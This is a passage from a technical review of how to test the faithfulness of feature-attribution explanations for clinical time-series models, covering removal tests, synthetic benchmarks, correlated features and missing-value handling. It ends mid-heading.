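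Baer and colleagues suggest that the replacement values resemble one of the classes. If a network has learned that a flat line at zero means class 0, replacing parts of a class 0 series with zeros will not change its prediction, however good the ranking is. On a similar dataset, FordB, they tried constant replacement values from −2 to 2, and the test was most sensitive at around 0.5.

Clinical models are likely to have the same problem, because a table of average values usually resembles a survivor's data. In the invented model, a patient with every cell at its reference value has a risk of 8%. Removing all of a patient's inputs therefore lowers a risk of 48% by 40 percentage points but raises a risk of 5% by only 3. The average size of the change is 6.7 points in a group with one such high-risk patient for every nine low-risk ones, and 21.5 points in an evenly divided group. A removal score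 can therefore differ between two hospitals just because their death rates differ.

The adjusted score shows the difference but not its cause. A class average of 0 can mean that the explanations for that class are bad or that the replacements cannot change the prediction. Reporting the score separately for high-risk and low-risk patients, with at least two masking rules, is more informative than reporting one adjusted number.

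Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) followed up with simulated data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They checked whether removal tests give better scores to the class with the better explanations. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, in 150 steps of noise. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in four others it was twice as long. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could also measure how well the highest contributions coincided with it.

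The explanations located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. Within each class and dataset, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a series with a good removal score was hardly more likely to have a well-located explanation. The removal test may still have been right, because a network may recognise a long pattern from its edges alone, and a faithful explanation would then highlight only part of it. But even in such simple data, researchers cannot rely on a removal score as a substitute for checking the location of contributions.

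### Removing a whole trajectory

The tests so far remove cells from one patient's table, so they apply to single explanations. To test an averaged contribution, researchers can remove a feature from the whole patient group. Permutation methods for temporal models do this by swapping a feature's complete series between patients. For example, each patient gets another patient's lactate results and keeps their own values for every other feature. Each lactate series remains realistic in itself, which would not be true if the software shuffled every hour separately.

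For an additive model, the contributions predict exactly what should happen. Let $C_i$ be the sum of patient i's lactate contributions over all hours, for one prediction. If patient i gets patient j's lactate series, the log-odds change by $C_j - C_i$. Over random pairs of patients, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C_j - C_i)^2\bigr] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(C),$$

so the typical change is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of the contributions. In the previous section's example, lactate, temperature and age all had a mean absolute contribution of 0.10. The typical change from exchanging them would be 0.62 for lactate, 0.14 for age and 0 for temperature, which contributes the same for everyone. The mean absolute contribution therefore cannot predict the result of this test, but the standard deviation can.

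Most networks are not additive, and for these the comparison tests whether the explanation is faithful. For each pair, researchers compute $C_j - C_i$ from the explanation, run the model with the exchanged series, and compare this difference with the change in the model's output. If the two differ widely, either lactate's effect depends on the patient's other measurements or the contributions are wrong. In both cases, a ranking or risk curve based on the contributions will not show how the model uses lactate.

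A similar test checks the signed average by setting every patient's lactate series to the reference value. If the model is additive and the contributions use the same reference, the average log-odds should fall by exactly the average of $C_i$. Another test shuffles the hours within each patient's series to check whether the model uses their order. If the predictions hardly change, a risk curve that ignores the patient's history leaves out little.

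Researchers have to decide which inputs to exchange as part of a trajectory. In the network that counts lactate tests, exchanging only the values does not change the predictions, but exchanging the values and the mask together does. Comparing the two exchanges shows that the model uses the timing of the lactate tests, not their results. Researchers should also exchange related features together, such as systolic pressure and shock index.

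Removing a whole group of inputs can also reveal effects that disappear when contributions are summed. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), a study of grocery sales, found that the summed SHAP values for promotions could be close to 0 for an item that was almost always on promotion, falsely suggesting that the model ignored promotions. Kechyn's alternative starts with every input at a reference value, restores one group at a time in a fixed order, and records how much the forecast changes at each step. These changes always add up to the total change in the forecast, but the amount assigned to each group depends on the order. For the term $1.2\,u\,v^2$, whichever feature is restored first gets 0 and the other gets 1.2.

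### A pass on average

The same study shows how much a good average can conceal. Kechyn trained one network on 174,685 series, each recording the daily sales of one item in one shop, and tested explanations for 30 of them. The deletion test removed inputs in order, starting with the most important, and measured how much faster the forecast changed than when inputs were removed in random order. The insertion test started from an empty input and restored the most important parts first. The ranking appears to come from SHAP rather than Kechyn's own method of restoring groups, so the results are evidence about SHAP.

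The average advantage over a random order was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and both were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01). But the advantage varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the advantages follow a normal distribution, the explanation did worse than a random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn states that the result holds for the series as a group, not for each one.

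Testing 3,000 series with the same spread would make the p-values tiny, but roughly the same share of explanations would still do worse than random. Clinical studies should report that share along with the average, and check whether it is higher among the sickest patients.

A ward can also run the test on an individual patient. Suppose the software removes the ten highest-ranked cells, then separately removes ten random cells a hundred times, and compares the changes in log-odds. If removing the highest-ranked cells causes a larger change than 98 of the 100 random removals, the explanation passes for this patient, at least under that masking rule. If the change is larger than in only 55 of them, the software should show the predicted risk without the coloured cells.

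## Tests against known answers

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed values. Researchers can avoid choosing a replacement by using synthetic data instead. If they plant a signal at known features and times, and nothing else in the data predicts the outcome, they can check whether those features and times receive the highest contributions.

The usual scores are precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that contain the signal, and recall is the share of signal cells that the explanation highlights. Suppose a researcher raises lactate at four hours in simulated patients who die. If an explanation highlights five cells, including three of the four with raised lactate, its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75.

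### Boxes hidden in noise

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 synthetic datasets of this kind. Each series is a table of 50 features by 50 time steps, filled with noise from one of seven random processes. In most datasets, the researchers add 1 to every cell in a box for series in the positive class and subtract 1 for series in the negative class. The box stays in the middle or moves from one series to the next, and its size ranges from under 5% to over 35% of the table.

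They tested ten explanation methods on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, and reported results for networks with an accuracy above 95%. The methods often found the right time steps but then highlighted nearly every feature in them. On a ward display, such a method would highlight the whole 10:00 column even if only lactate mattered. The type of network affected the scores more than the explanation method did.

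The table shows results for a convolutional network. The scores are areas under the curves that plot precision and recall as the explanation highlights more cells, with cells weighted by the size of their contributions.

| Method | Precision, middle box | Recall, middle box | Precision, moving box | Recall, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
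| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT. A box of normal size covers more than 35% of the table, so choosing cells at random would give a precision above 0.35. If the middle box in these results was that size, the first three methods did about as well as chance.

The researchers proposed the rescaling in the last row as a remedy. They measure how much the explanation changes when they blank a whole time step and when they blank a whole feature, then multiply the two numbers. This suits the benchmark because multiplying feature scores by time scores naturally produces a box of high scores. It would work less well for a patient whose lactate mattered only at hour 4 and whose blood pressure mattered only at hour 1, because lactate at hour 1 and blood pressure at hour 4 would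 also get high scores.

Ismail and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked cells with noise and measured how much accuracy fell. The methods that lowered accuracy fastest mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so the researchers conclude that a steep fall is not evidence of a correct explanation. But these methods may have found the few cells the network relied on, in which case the answer key was wrong.

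### The key describes the data

A faithful explanation reflects what the model uses, which may not include everything the researcher planted. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) make it their main objection to the benchmark. Scoring an explanation against the known answer assumes that the network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else, and either assumption can be false.

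A short calculation shows how little of a box a network needs. Take the version with independent standard normal noise, and suppose the network simply adds up k cells of the box. The sum averages +k for one class and −k for the other, with a standard deviation of √k, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi(\sqrt{k}),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 84% for one cell, 92% for two and 96% for three. A box covering 35% of the table has 875 cells, and three of them are enough to pass the 95% threshold. A faithful explanation of such a network would have a recall of 0.3%, while an explanation that highlighted the entire box would get a perfect score and be almost entirely wrong. Trained networks probably use many more than three cells, but the key cannot show how many.

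Turbé and colleagues designed a task that is harder to solve from only part of the signal. Each series has six features and 500 time steps. Two randomly chosen features each contain a short wave with a frequency between 10 and 50 Hz, and the network has to predict whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. Some of the other features contain square waves as distractors. A network that used only one of the two frequencies would be right at most 75% of the time, so higher accuracy shows that it uses both. However, each wave lasts two to ten cycles, and the network might measure the frequency from just a few of them.

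They therefore score explanations by replacing the highest-ranked cells with noise and measuring the relative fall in the predicted probability, rather than by precision and recall. The networks' training data included series with random stretches of noise, which makes the altered series less unusual for them.

| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
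| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random order | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

KernelSHAP did worse than a random order on two of the three networks, although the paper describes the advantage over random removal as systematic. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity and used the same reference values here, so the large gap between them must come from estimation error, which is easy to make with 3,000 cells. The use of SHAP is therefore little evidence that a study's explanations are faithful unless the study also reports how accurate its estimates were.

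The sizes of the contributions were less reliable than their order. A cell with 10% of the total contribution did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. Part of this mismatch is expected, because most methods used average values as the reference while the test inserted noise.

### Decoys and unmarked clues

A July 2026 benchmark shows what happens when a model uses a signal that the answer key leaves out. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates four channels over 96 time steps, and the model forecasts the next 24. About half of the channels contain an event that affects the future. The event is a six-step bump in the pulse version and a 24-step ramp in the trend version. The decoy version uses the bump and adds a weaker, noisier copy of it elsewhere in the same channel, but the key marks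 only the original.

The scores below are AUROCs, here the chance that a randomly chosen planted cell ranks above a randomly chosen other cell.

| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own mask | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp's own contributions | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
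| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |
| Random | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

IB-Forecast, the paper's own model, selects a small part of the input and computes its forecast from that part. PatchDecomp's forecast is an exact sum of contributions from short stretches of the series. The other methods in the table explain IB-Forecast. IB-Forecast's mask ranks first on this measure, but it highlights many cells around each event. On the pulse data, its precision score is 0.471, compared with 0.755 for PatchDecomp.

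The copy helps predict the future, and Zheng and colleagues attribute PatchDecomp's lower decoy score to its use of the copy. A faithful explanation of PatchDecomp shows that use and loses points for it. The problem is even clearer in their own model. When they weakened the training penalty that limits how much information the mask lets through, the model selected the copy, and its decoy score fell from between 0.85 and 0.88 to between 0.09 and 0.36. The mask determined the forecast in the same way before and after the change, so the score measured whether the model selected the signal that the researchers intended.

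Changing a cell outside the mask can change the forecast, because the part of the network that chooses the mask reads every cell and may then select different ones. The paper's claim that cells outside the mask cannot influence the forecast holds only while the mask stays fixed.

In the trend data, the future depends on how far the ramp rises, which a network could work out from a few readings at each end. The answer key marks all 24 steps as important, and Zheng and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason all the methods scored low. A clinical benchmark that added an artificial fall in blood pressure would have the same problem.

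*AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data with clues that are labelled as background in the answer key. In two of its datasets, the class determines two short patterns in a series of 128 steps. One of these datasets also has a weak offset along a whole channel that depends on the class, and the other has a strong distractor that does not. Integrated gradients had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.458 with the offset and 0.734 with the distractor, compared with 0.39 for a random ranking in both datasets.

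The offset could be a very good clue. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the average over 128 steps has a standard error of only 0.016, and a network could detect even an offset of 0.05. The low score may therefore correctly reflect the network's use of the offset. Running the network again on the test series with the offset removed would show whether the network used it.

### Checking which planted cells the network uses

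Researchers can correct the key by testing the network before they score any explanation:

1. Keep the planted cells and replace all other cells with new noise. If accuracy stays the same, the planted signal is enough for the network.
2. Replace the planted signal with noise and keep everything else. If accuracy stays above chance, the network has found a shortcut.
3. Replace the planted cells a few at a time and record the change in log-odds. Cells that never change the output do not belong in the key for this network.

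A network can pass the first two checks while using little of the signal. In the box example, a network that adds up only three cells would pass both, and the third check would remove the other 872 cells from the answer key. This check works better on log-odds than on accuracy, because a network that adds up hundreds of cells will still classify nearly every series correctly after losing a few.

These tests also remove values, but the researcher knows the process that generated the noise and can draw replacements from it. The altered series can still be unlike the training data. In Ismail and colleagues' box datasets, every training series contains a complete box, so the network was never trained on a series with only half a box.

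Another option is to plant so little signal that a network needs all of it. If four cells are planted in standard normal noise, the best possible accuracy is 96% using any three of them and 98% using all four. A network that reaches 98% on a large test set must therefore use all four.

### Planting signals in patient records

Independent noise lacks the gaps, repeated values and related measurements of hospital data. A semi-synthetic benchmark keeps real patient records and simulates only part of the problem. The two ways of doing this have different weaknesses.

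A researcher can keep the real measurements and simulate only the outcome, for example by adding 1.5 to a patient's log-odds of death if lactate exceeded 4 in the last six hours. The network's inputs are then realistic, but they are still correlated, so the network can use falling blood pressure as a stand-in for high lactate. The kidney-injury test of Hardt and colleagues had the same weakness.

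The researcher can instead change the measurements, for example by adding 20 beats per minute to the heart rate from hour 30 to hour 35 in a random half of the patients, and train the network to identify this half. Because the choice is random, blood pressure and lactate carry no information about it, and the network has to find the planted change. The researcher must also decide whether to recalculate derived features such as shock index from the new heart rate. Recalculating shock index makes it a second clue, which belongs in the answer key. Leaving it unchanged also creates a clue, because it no longer matches the heart rate.

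The second design has a clearer answer key, but the task is easier. It can show that a method finds a sudden change in data with real gaps and filled-in values. It gives less evidence about how well the method explains a mortality model, which combines many weak, related signals.

### Models with known contributions

The objection to answer keys does not apply when the researcher knows the model itself. Logistic regression is the simplest case. A researcher can run an explanation program on it as if it were a black box and compare the results, cell by cell, with the exact contributions. Any difference comes from sampling error, a different reference or a fault in the software.

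A fully diagonal I-RNN provides a more demanding test. Its state carries over from one hour to the next, so no term in the model belongs to lactate at 10:00 alone. But lactate as a whole has its own term $f_d$. If the measurement times stay fixed, both exact Shapley values with a fixed reference series and exact integrated gradients must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_{t,d} = f_d(x_{1,d},\dots,x_{T,d}) - f_d(x'_{1,d},\dots,x'_{T,d})$$

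for every feature d. This is much stricter than ordinary completeness. It would catch a program that moved part of lactate's contribution to heart rate. It would not catch one that assigned lactate's contribution to the wrong hour.

Some models whose output is an exact sum of contributions are still unsuitable as test beds. In PatchDecomp and in the AnchorMoE model of Xie and colleagues, the contribution of one stretch of the series also depends on the other stretches. Removing a stretch therefore changes the remaining contributions, so its own reported contribution does not predict how the output will change.

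Known contributions can also reveal faults in a removal test. DLinear is a forecasting model that computes each future value as a weighted sum of past values, so the contribution of each past value is known exactly. Zheng and colleagues scored these contributions by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, after scaling both. The exact contributions scored 0.39 on one dataset and 0.84 on another, because DLinear spreads its weight over the whole series and the test removes or keeps only 14% to 20% of the cells. So if another method scored 0.39 on the first dataset, the score could reflect how the model spreads its weight rather than a fault in the explanation.

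Additive test beds cannot resolve disagreements about interactions, such as how to divide the term $1.2\,u\,v^2$ from the first section between $u$ and $v$. The three small functions in the 2026 critique of marginal methods test such cases, but their expected scores depend on the definition of importance used in the critique.

### A simulated test for a risk curve

The published I-RNN curves average over patients with different histories. A simulation can measure how much this matters, because the researcher can switch the effect of history on and off. Let $x_T$ be a patient's latest systolic pressure and $x_{T-3}$ the pressure three hours earlier. The true log-odds of death are

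$$\eta = -2 + s(x_T) + \theta\,(x_{T-3} - x_T), \qquad s(x) = 0.04\,\max(0,\,110 - x).$$

The planted curve s is flat above 110 mmHg and rises to 0.80 at 90. The last term raises the risk if pressure has fallen, and θ sets its strength. The test then goes as follows:

1. Simulate 24 hourly pressures for 20,000 patients, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. Each hour's distance from 120 is 0.93 times the previous distance plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5.5.
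2. Simulate the deaths twice, once with θ = 0 and once with θ = 0.03. With θ = 0.03, a fall of 20 mmHg in three hours adds 0.6 to the log-odds.
3. Train an I-RNN on each version with several random seeds, and compare its predicted log-odds with the true ones on new patients.
4. Draw the risk curve $\hat s$ from the network's contributions $c_i$, without the output bias. Shift the curve and the contributions so that each has the same average as s.
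5. Calculate two errors over the new patients:

$$E_{\text{rule}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i\bigl(\hat s(x_{i,T}) - s(x_{i,T})\bigr)^2}, \qquad E_{\text{model}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i\bigl(\hat s(x_{i,T}) - c_i\bigr)^2}.$$

$E_{\text{rule}}$ measures the curve's error against the function planted in the data. Faithfulness is measured by $E_{\text{model}}$, the curve's error against the network's own contributions.

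For a network that learns the true log-odds perfectly, the results follow from the formulas. With these settings, pressures three hours apart have a correlation of 0.80. Patients whose pressure is 90 mmHg now had an average of 96 three hours ago, with a standard deviation of 9. The average fall of 6 mmHg adds 0.18 to the curve, and the variation in this fall between patients creates an error of 0.27 for a typical patient.

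| | Trend off (θ = 0) | Trend on (θ = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted curve at 90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Risk curve at 90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| $E_{\text{rule}}$ | 0 | 0.09 |
| $E_{\text{model}}$ | 0 | 0.27 |

The curve correctly shows 0.98, including the extra 0.18, as the average contribution of patients at 90, but this average depends on which patients are included. At a hospital where the correlation is only 0.50, the blood pressure of patients at 90 would have fallen by 15 mmHg on average, and the same network would produce a curve with a height of 1.25. A reader comparing the two curves would wrongly conclude that the hospitals used different models.

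A trained network will not match these numbers exactly. The I-RNN has only one state number for blood pressure and may not learn a precise three-hour comparison. A small $E_{\text{model}}$ could then mean that the network did not learn the trend, so the comparison in step 3 is necessary. Raising θ in small steps also helps, because $E_{\text{model}}$ should grow in proportion if the network keeps learning the trend.

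When the trend is switched off, any errors must come from training, smoothing or averaging over time. Averaging can cause large errors. Suppose a network adds the same straight-line function of blood pressure to the log-odds at every hour, and a researcher plots each patient's 24-hour average contribution against their last pressure. Patients whose last pressure was 90 averaged about 105 over the 24 hours, so the plotted line has about half the true slope.

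### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018. Turbé and colleagues cite that work as evidence that some explanations appeal to experts but do not depend on the model.

To run the check, researchers compute the contributions for a set of patients, randomise the model's weights, compute the contributions again, and correlate the two sets. A program that highlights the most abnormal values without running the model would fail because it would produce the same contributions both times.

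Comparing only the rankings can be too strict. Suppose a patient has one value four standard deviations from the reference and eleven values half a standard deviation away. In a logistic regression with random, normally distributed weights, the exact contributions rank the abnormal value first about 80% of the time, because its weight is multiplied by a larger distance. The random model's ranking will therefore often resemble the trained model's, even though both explanations are faithful. The signs are more informative because a random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. A better test is therefore to correlate the signed contributions and average over many sets of random weights.

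Risk curves should also be tested on networks with random weights. Across many such networks, the curve for lactate should rise about as often as it falls. If it rises for nearly all of them, the shape comes from the data or the plotting software. Researchers can also shuffle the outcomes between patients and retrain the network. The curves should then be nearly flat, because the outcomes are no longer related to the patients' data.

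Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A program that computed exact contributions and then reversed every sign would pass, and so would the display that credited the lactate value with the effect of ordering a test. The I-RNN's contributions are almost certain to pass because they are calculated directly from the weights.

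## Correlated and missing measurements

A researcher can make the features in simulated data independent of each other, but hospital measurements are often correlated. For example, haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, nearly always rises and falls with haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. As a rule of thumb, haematocrit in per cent is three times haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. A model can get the same information from either measurement, so the data don't determine how much weight each should have.

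### Three models with the same predictions

Suppose the rule of thumb holds exactly for every patient in the training data. Each model below predicts log-odds of −1 for a patient with a haemoglobin of 13 and a haematocrit of 39. The third column gives the contributions of haemoglobin and haematocrit for an anaemic patient with values of 9 and 27.

| Model | Added to the log-odds | Contributions at 9 and 27 | Predicted risk at 9 and 27 | Predicted risk at 9 and 33 |
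|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 × (haemoglobin − 13) | +1.2 and 0 | 55% | 55% |
| B | −0.1 × (haematocrit − 39) | 0 and +1.2 | 55% | 40% |
| C | −0.15 × (haemoglobin − 13) − 0.05 × (haematocrit − 39) | +0.6 and +0.6 | 55% | 48% |

The models make the same prediction for every patient in the training data, as does any other model in which haemoglobin's weight plus three times haematocrit's weight equals −0.3. Weights of −0.6 for haemoglobin and +0.1 for haematocrit meet this condition, and they would give the anaemic patient contributions of +2.4 and −1.2, as if a low haematocrit were protective.

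More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these models, so the training method determines which one is learned. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Lasso, a regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero, selects a few features from a correlated group, while the related Elastic Net spreads the weight across the group. In a recurrent network, the result may depend on the random starting weights.

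Training fixes the weights, which removes the ambiguity. In iron deficiency, red cells contain less haemoglobin than usual, so a patient might have a haemoglobin of 9 and a haematocrit of 33. The three models' predictions for this patient differ by up to 15 percentage points (last column). An explanation of model A that assigns any importance to haematocrit is therefore unfaithful, even if no patient in the training data could reveal the mistake.

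### Independent and conditional replacement

Software that computes Shapley values has to fill in the cells treated as unknown. Independent replacement draws an unknown haemoglobin value from the whole population, regardless of the patient's haematocrit. Conditional replacement draws it only from patients with the same haematocrit, so a haematocrit of 27 always gives a haemoglobin of 9.

Take model A, the anaemic patient and a population that averages 13 and 39. With independent replacement, knowing the haematocrit doesn't change the expected prediction, so haematocrit gets 0 and haemoglobin gets +1.2. In general, as Chen and colleagues show, a linear model with weights β and feature means μ gives

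$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i).$$

With conditional replacement, knowing either measurement alone raises the expected log-odds by 1.2. The measurement added first is credited with the full 1.2 and the other with nothing, so each averages +0.6 over the two orders.

Conditional replacement also gives +0.6 and +0.6 for models B and C, and for the model with weights of −0.6 and +0.1. It depends only on predictions for patients who could occur, and all these models make the same predictions for those patients. It shows how much a measurement reveals about the prediction, whereas independent replacement shows how the prediction would change if one cell changed and the others stayed the same. Faithfulness depends on the second, because a model uses a cell if changing that cell alone can change the output.

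An unused feature can get credit even when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, where the model outputs the first. Suppose the second input matches the first 90% of the time. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives 0.3 to the first and 0.2 to the second, while independent replacement gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

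Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model of five-year mortality trained on survey data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index some importance and reduced the importance of the other features. The researchers consider this useful for detecting when a model relies on permitted features as stand-ins for a forbidden one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such cases the "indirect influence" debate.

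Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose of the explanation. On loan data, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the mean and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. Independent replacement did much better, but this was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the contribution it assigns to a feature is exactly the change this test measures. In a second experiment, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Explaining a Lasso model with conditional replacement recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. This helps a biologist looking for causes but would mislead a hospital checking which features its model uses.

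Independent replacement also has a serious drawback, because it runs the model on patients who may not exist, such as one with a haemoglobin of 9 and a haematocrit of 45. A linear model still gives sensible output for such patients, but a network's output can be arbitrary, as in the earlier example of drugs that intensive care never used. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management for this reason, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all uses. Conditional replacement also requires a second model to describe how the features are related, and any errors in that model affect the contributions.

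The simplest solution for near-duplicates is to replace both together. The pair then gets +1.2 under all the models above, with either kind of replacement. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 3,905 cancer patients and masked its features one at a time and in pairs. Two of the model's inputs estimate kidney filtration from creatinine and age. Masking one estimate lowered the AUROC for kidney disease by 0.043, masking the other lowered it by 0.039, and masking both lowered it by 0.086. A ranking that lists the two estimates separately makes kidney filtration look about half as important as it is to this model.

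The same study illustrates the difference between how much a fixed model relies on a feature and how much that feature adds to the other data. For cardiovascular disease, masking age reduced accuracy more than masking any other feature. But when the researchers retrained the model without age, its median AUROC across all diagnoses changed by only 0.004. Lübberstedt and colleagues suggest that the retrained model recovers age from the two filtration estimates. On an outside registry that lacks both estimates, leaving out age lowered AUROC by more than 0.02.

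### The I-RNN's ranking and XGBoost's

These are the top eight places in the two rankings that Rahman and colleagues called similar, with the feature's place in the other ranking in brackets:

| Place | I-RNN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Haemoglobin (17) | Haematocrit (10) |
| 2 | Shock index (8) | Central venous pressure (5) |
| 3 | Systolic pressure (3) | Systolic pressure (3) |
| 4 | Temperature (13) | Inspired oxygen (12) |
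| 5 | Central venous pressure (2) | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood (13) |
| 6 | Heart rate (15) | Bilirubin (11) |
| 7 | Base excess (21) | Mean airway pressure (15) |
| 8 | Diastolic pressure (9) | Shock index (2) |

The paper does not report a rank correlation. The value of 0.17 mentioned earlier comes from the differences d between each feature's two places, for n = 21 features:

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 1280}{21 \times 440} \approx 0.17.$$

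Two random orders of 21 features would agree at least this well nearly a quarter of the time. Counting haemoglobin and haematocrit as one feature, in first place on both lists, raises the correlation to 0.41. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because merging the pair removes the most obvious disagreement between the lists. Rahman and colleagues are right that red-cell measurements and systolic pressure rank near the top in both models, but "blood pressures" is too broad, because mean pressure ranks 17th in one list and 12th in the other.

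Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models. XGBoost can combine heart rate and systolic pressure itself, but the additive network cannot, so their ratio, the shock index, is more useful to it. XGBoost also receives six summaries of each feature, and the paper doesn't explain how it combines their SHAP values into one number. If the minimum contributes −0.2 and the maximum +0.3, the feature scores 0.1 if the signed values are added and 0.5 if their absolute values are added.

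None of this is good evidence for or against either explanation, since models A and B have opposite rankings and both are exactly right. Agreement is weak evidence too, because two explanations can share the same error. If both models depend on how often staff order lactate, but both explanations attribute the effect to the lactate result, the rankings will match and both will be wrong.

The researchers trained each model on five random splits of the data, so they could compare the five I-RNNs with each other. If haemoglobin ranked first in one and tenth in another, while haematocrit moved the opposite way and the AUROC stayed the same, haemoglobin's place in the published ranking would be due largely to chance in training. A risk curve would have the same problem. The paper plots a curve for haematocrit but not for haemoglobin, which ranks first, so readers see only part of the network's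 response to anaemia.

### What a filled-in value contributes

Forward filling creates exact duplicates. If a laboratory reports lactate every eight hours and the model makes its prediction just before the next report, the last eight lactate cells are identical. A model that puts a weight of 0.4 on the latest cell and one that puts 0.05 on each of the eight make the same predictions, but their explanations highlight different hours. Their predictions will differ once the hospital tests lactate every hour.

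The contribution of a filled cell can be faithful to the model, but it reflects an old result and the assumption that nothing has changed since. The explanation is clearer if the contributions of the original value and its copies are added up and printed next to the original test. In the first section's table, lactate contributed −0.05 at each of hours 1 to 3. Only the hour 1 value came from a blood test, so that test's total contribution is −0.15.

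Filling missing values with the mean is riskier. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained an additive model of boosted trees on MIMIC-II to predict death in intensive care. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous and values around 1,000 are healthy. Staff had not measured the ratio in 60% of patients, mostly because those patients seemed to be breathing well, and the data listed the mean, 323.6, for all of them. The model's risk curve drops sharply at 323.6, as if this mediocre value were as safe as 1,000.

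The curve is faithful to the model, which does predict a low risk at that value. But the label is wrong for most of the patients there, whose low risk reflects that nobody thought they needed the test. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 gets the same reassuring contribution but may be in danger. More sophisticated methods of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. Two of them filled in values well below 1,000, which lowered the predicted risk across a wider range of low ratios.

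The I-RNN's data have the same weakness. Rahman and colleagues enter zero, the mean of the standardised inputs, for any feature that staff never measured. Trees can learn a narrow dip at one value, but a small recurrent network would probably spread the effect over nearby values. LOWESS smoothing would make the effect even harder to see in the risk curve.

### When ordering the test is the signal

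Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, they found that having the test ordered, whatever its result, was associated with the odds of survival. The timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests for which they could compare the two. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that hospitals take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a test at another time often means that someone is worried.

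Filling in missing values hides which measurements were missing. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) proves that this can reduce a model's accuracy even when every filled-in value is correct. Suppose doctors order lactate tests for patients who look grey, and nothing else in the record reflects how a patient looks. Once every missing lactate value is filled in, the record no longer shows which patients looked grey.

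Researchers have therefore given networks the missingness pattern as an input for years, and *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) even trained models on the pattern alone. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, measured the benefit for GRU-type networks. Adding the pattern improved the AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7% when the network classified a complete record. In hourly sepsis prediction at a hospital not used for training, the network without the pattern did slightly better. Adding the pattern led to earlier detection but more false alarms.

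Rahman and colleagues leave out missingness indicators because they want a model to learn physiology instead of "clinical vigilance". That is a good reason, but without an indicator, an explanation attributes any effect of missingness to the measurement itself. The models in *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* receive indicators, and the missingness of AFP, a liver tumour marker, is listed separately among the important features.

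### Does leaving out the indicators keep the signal out?

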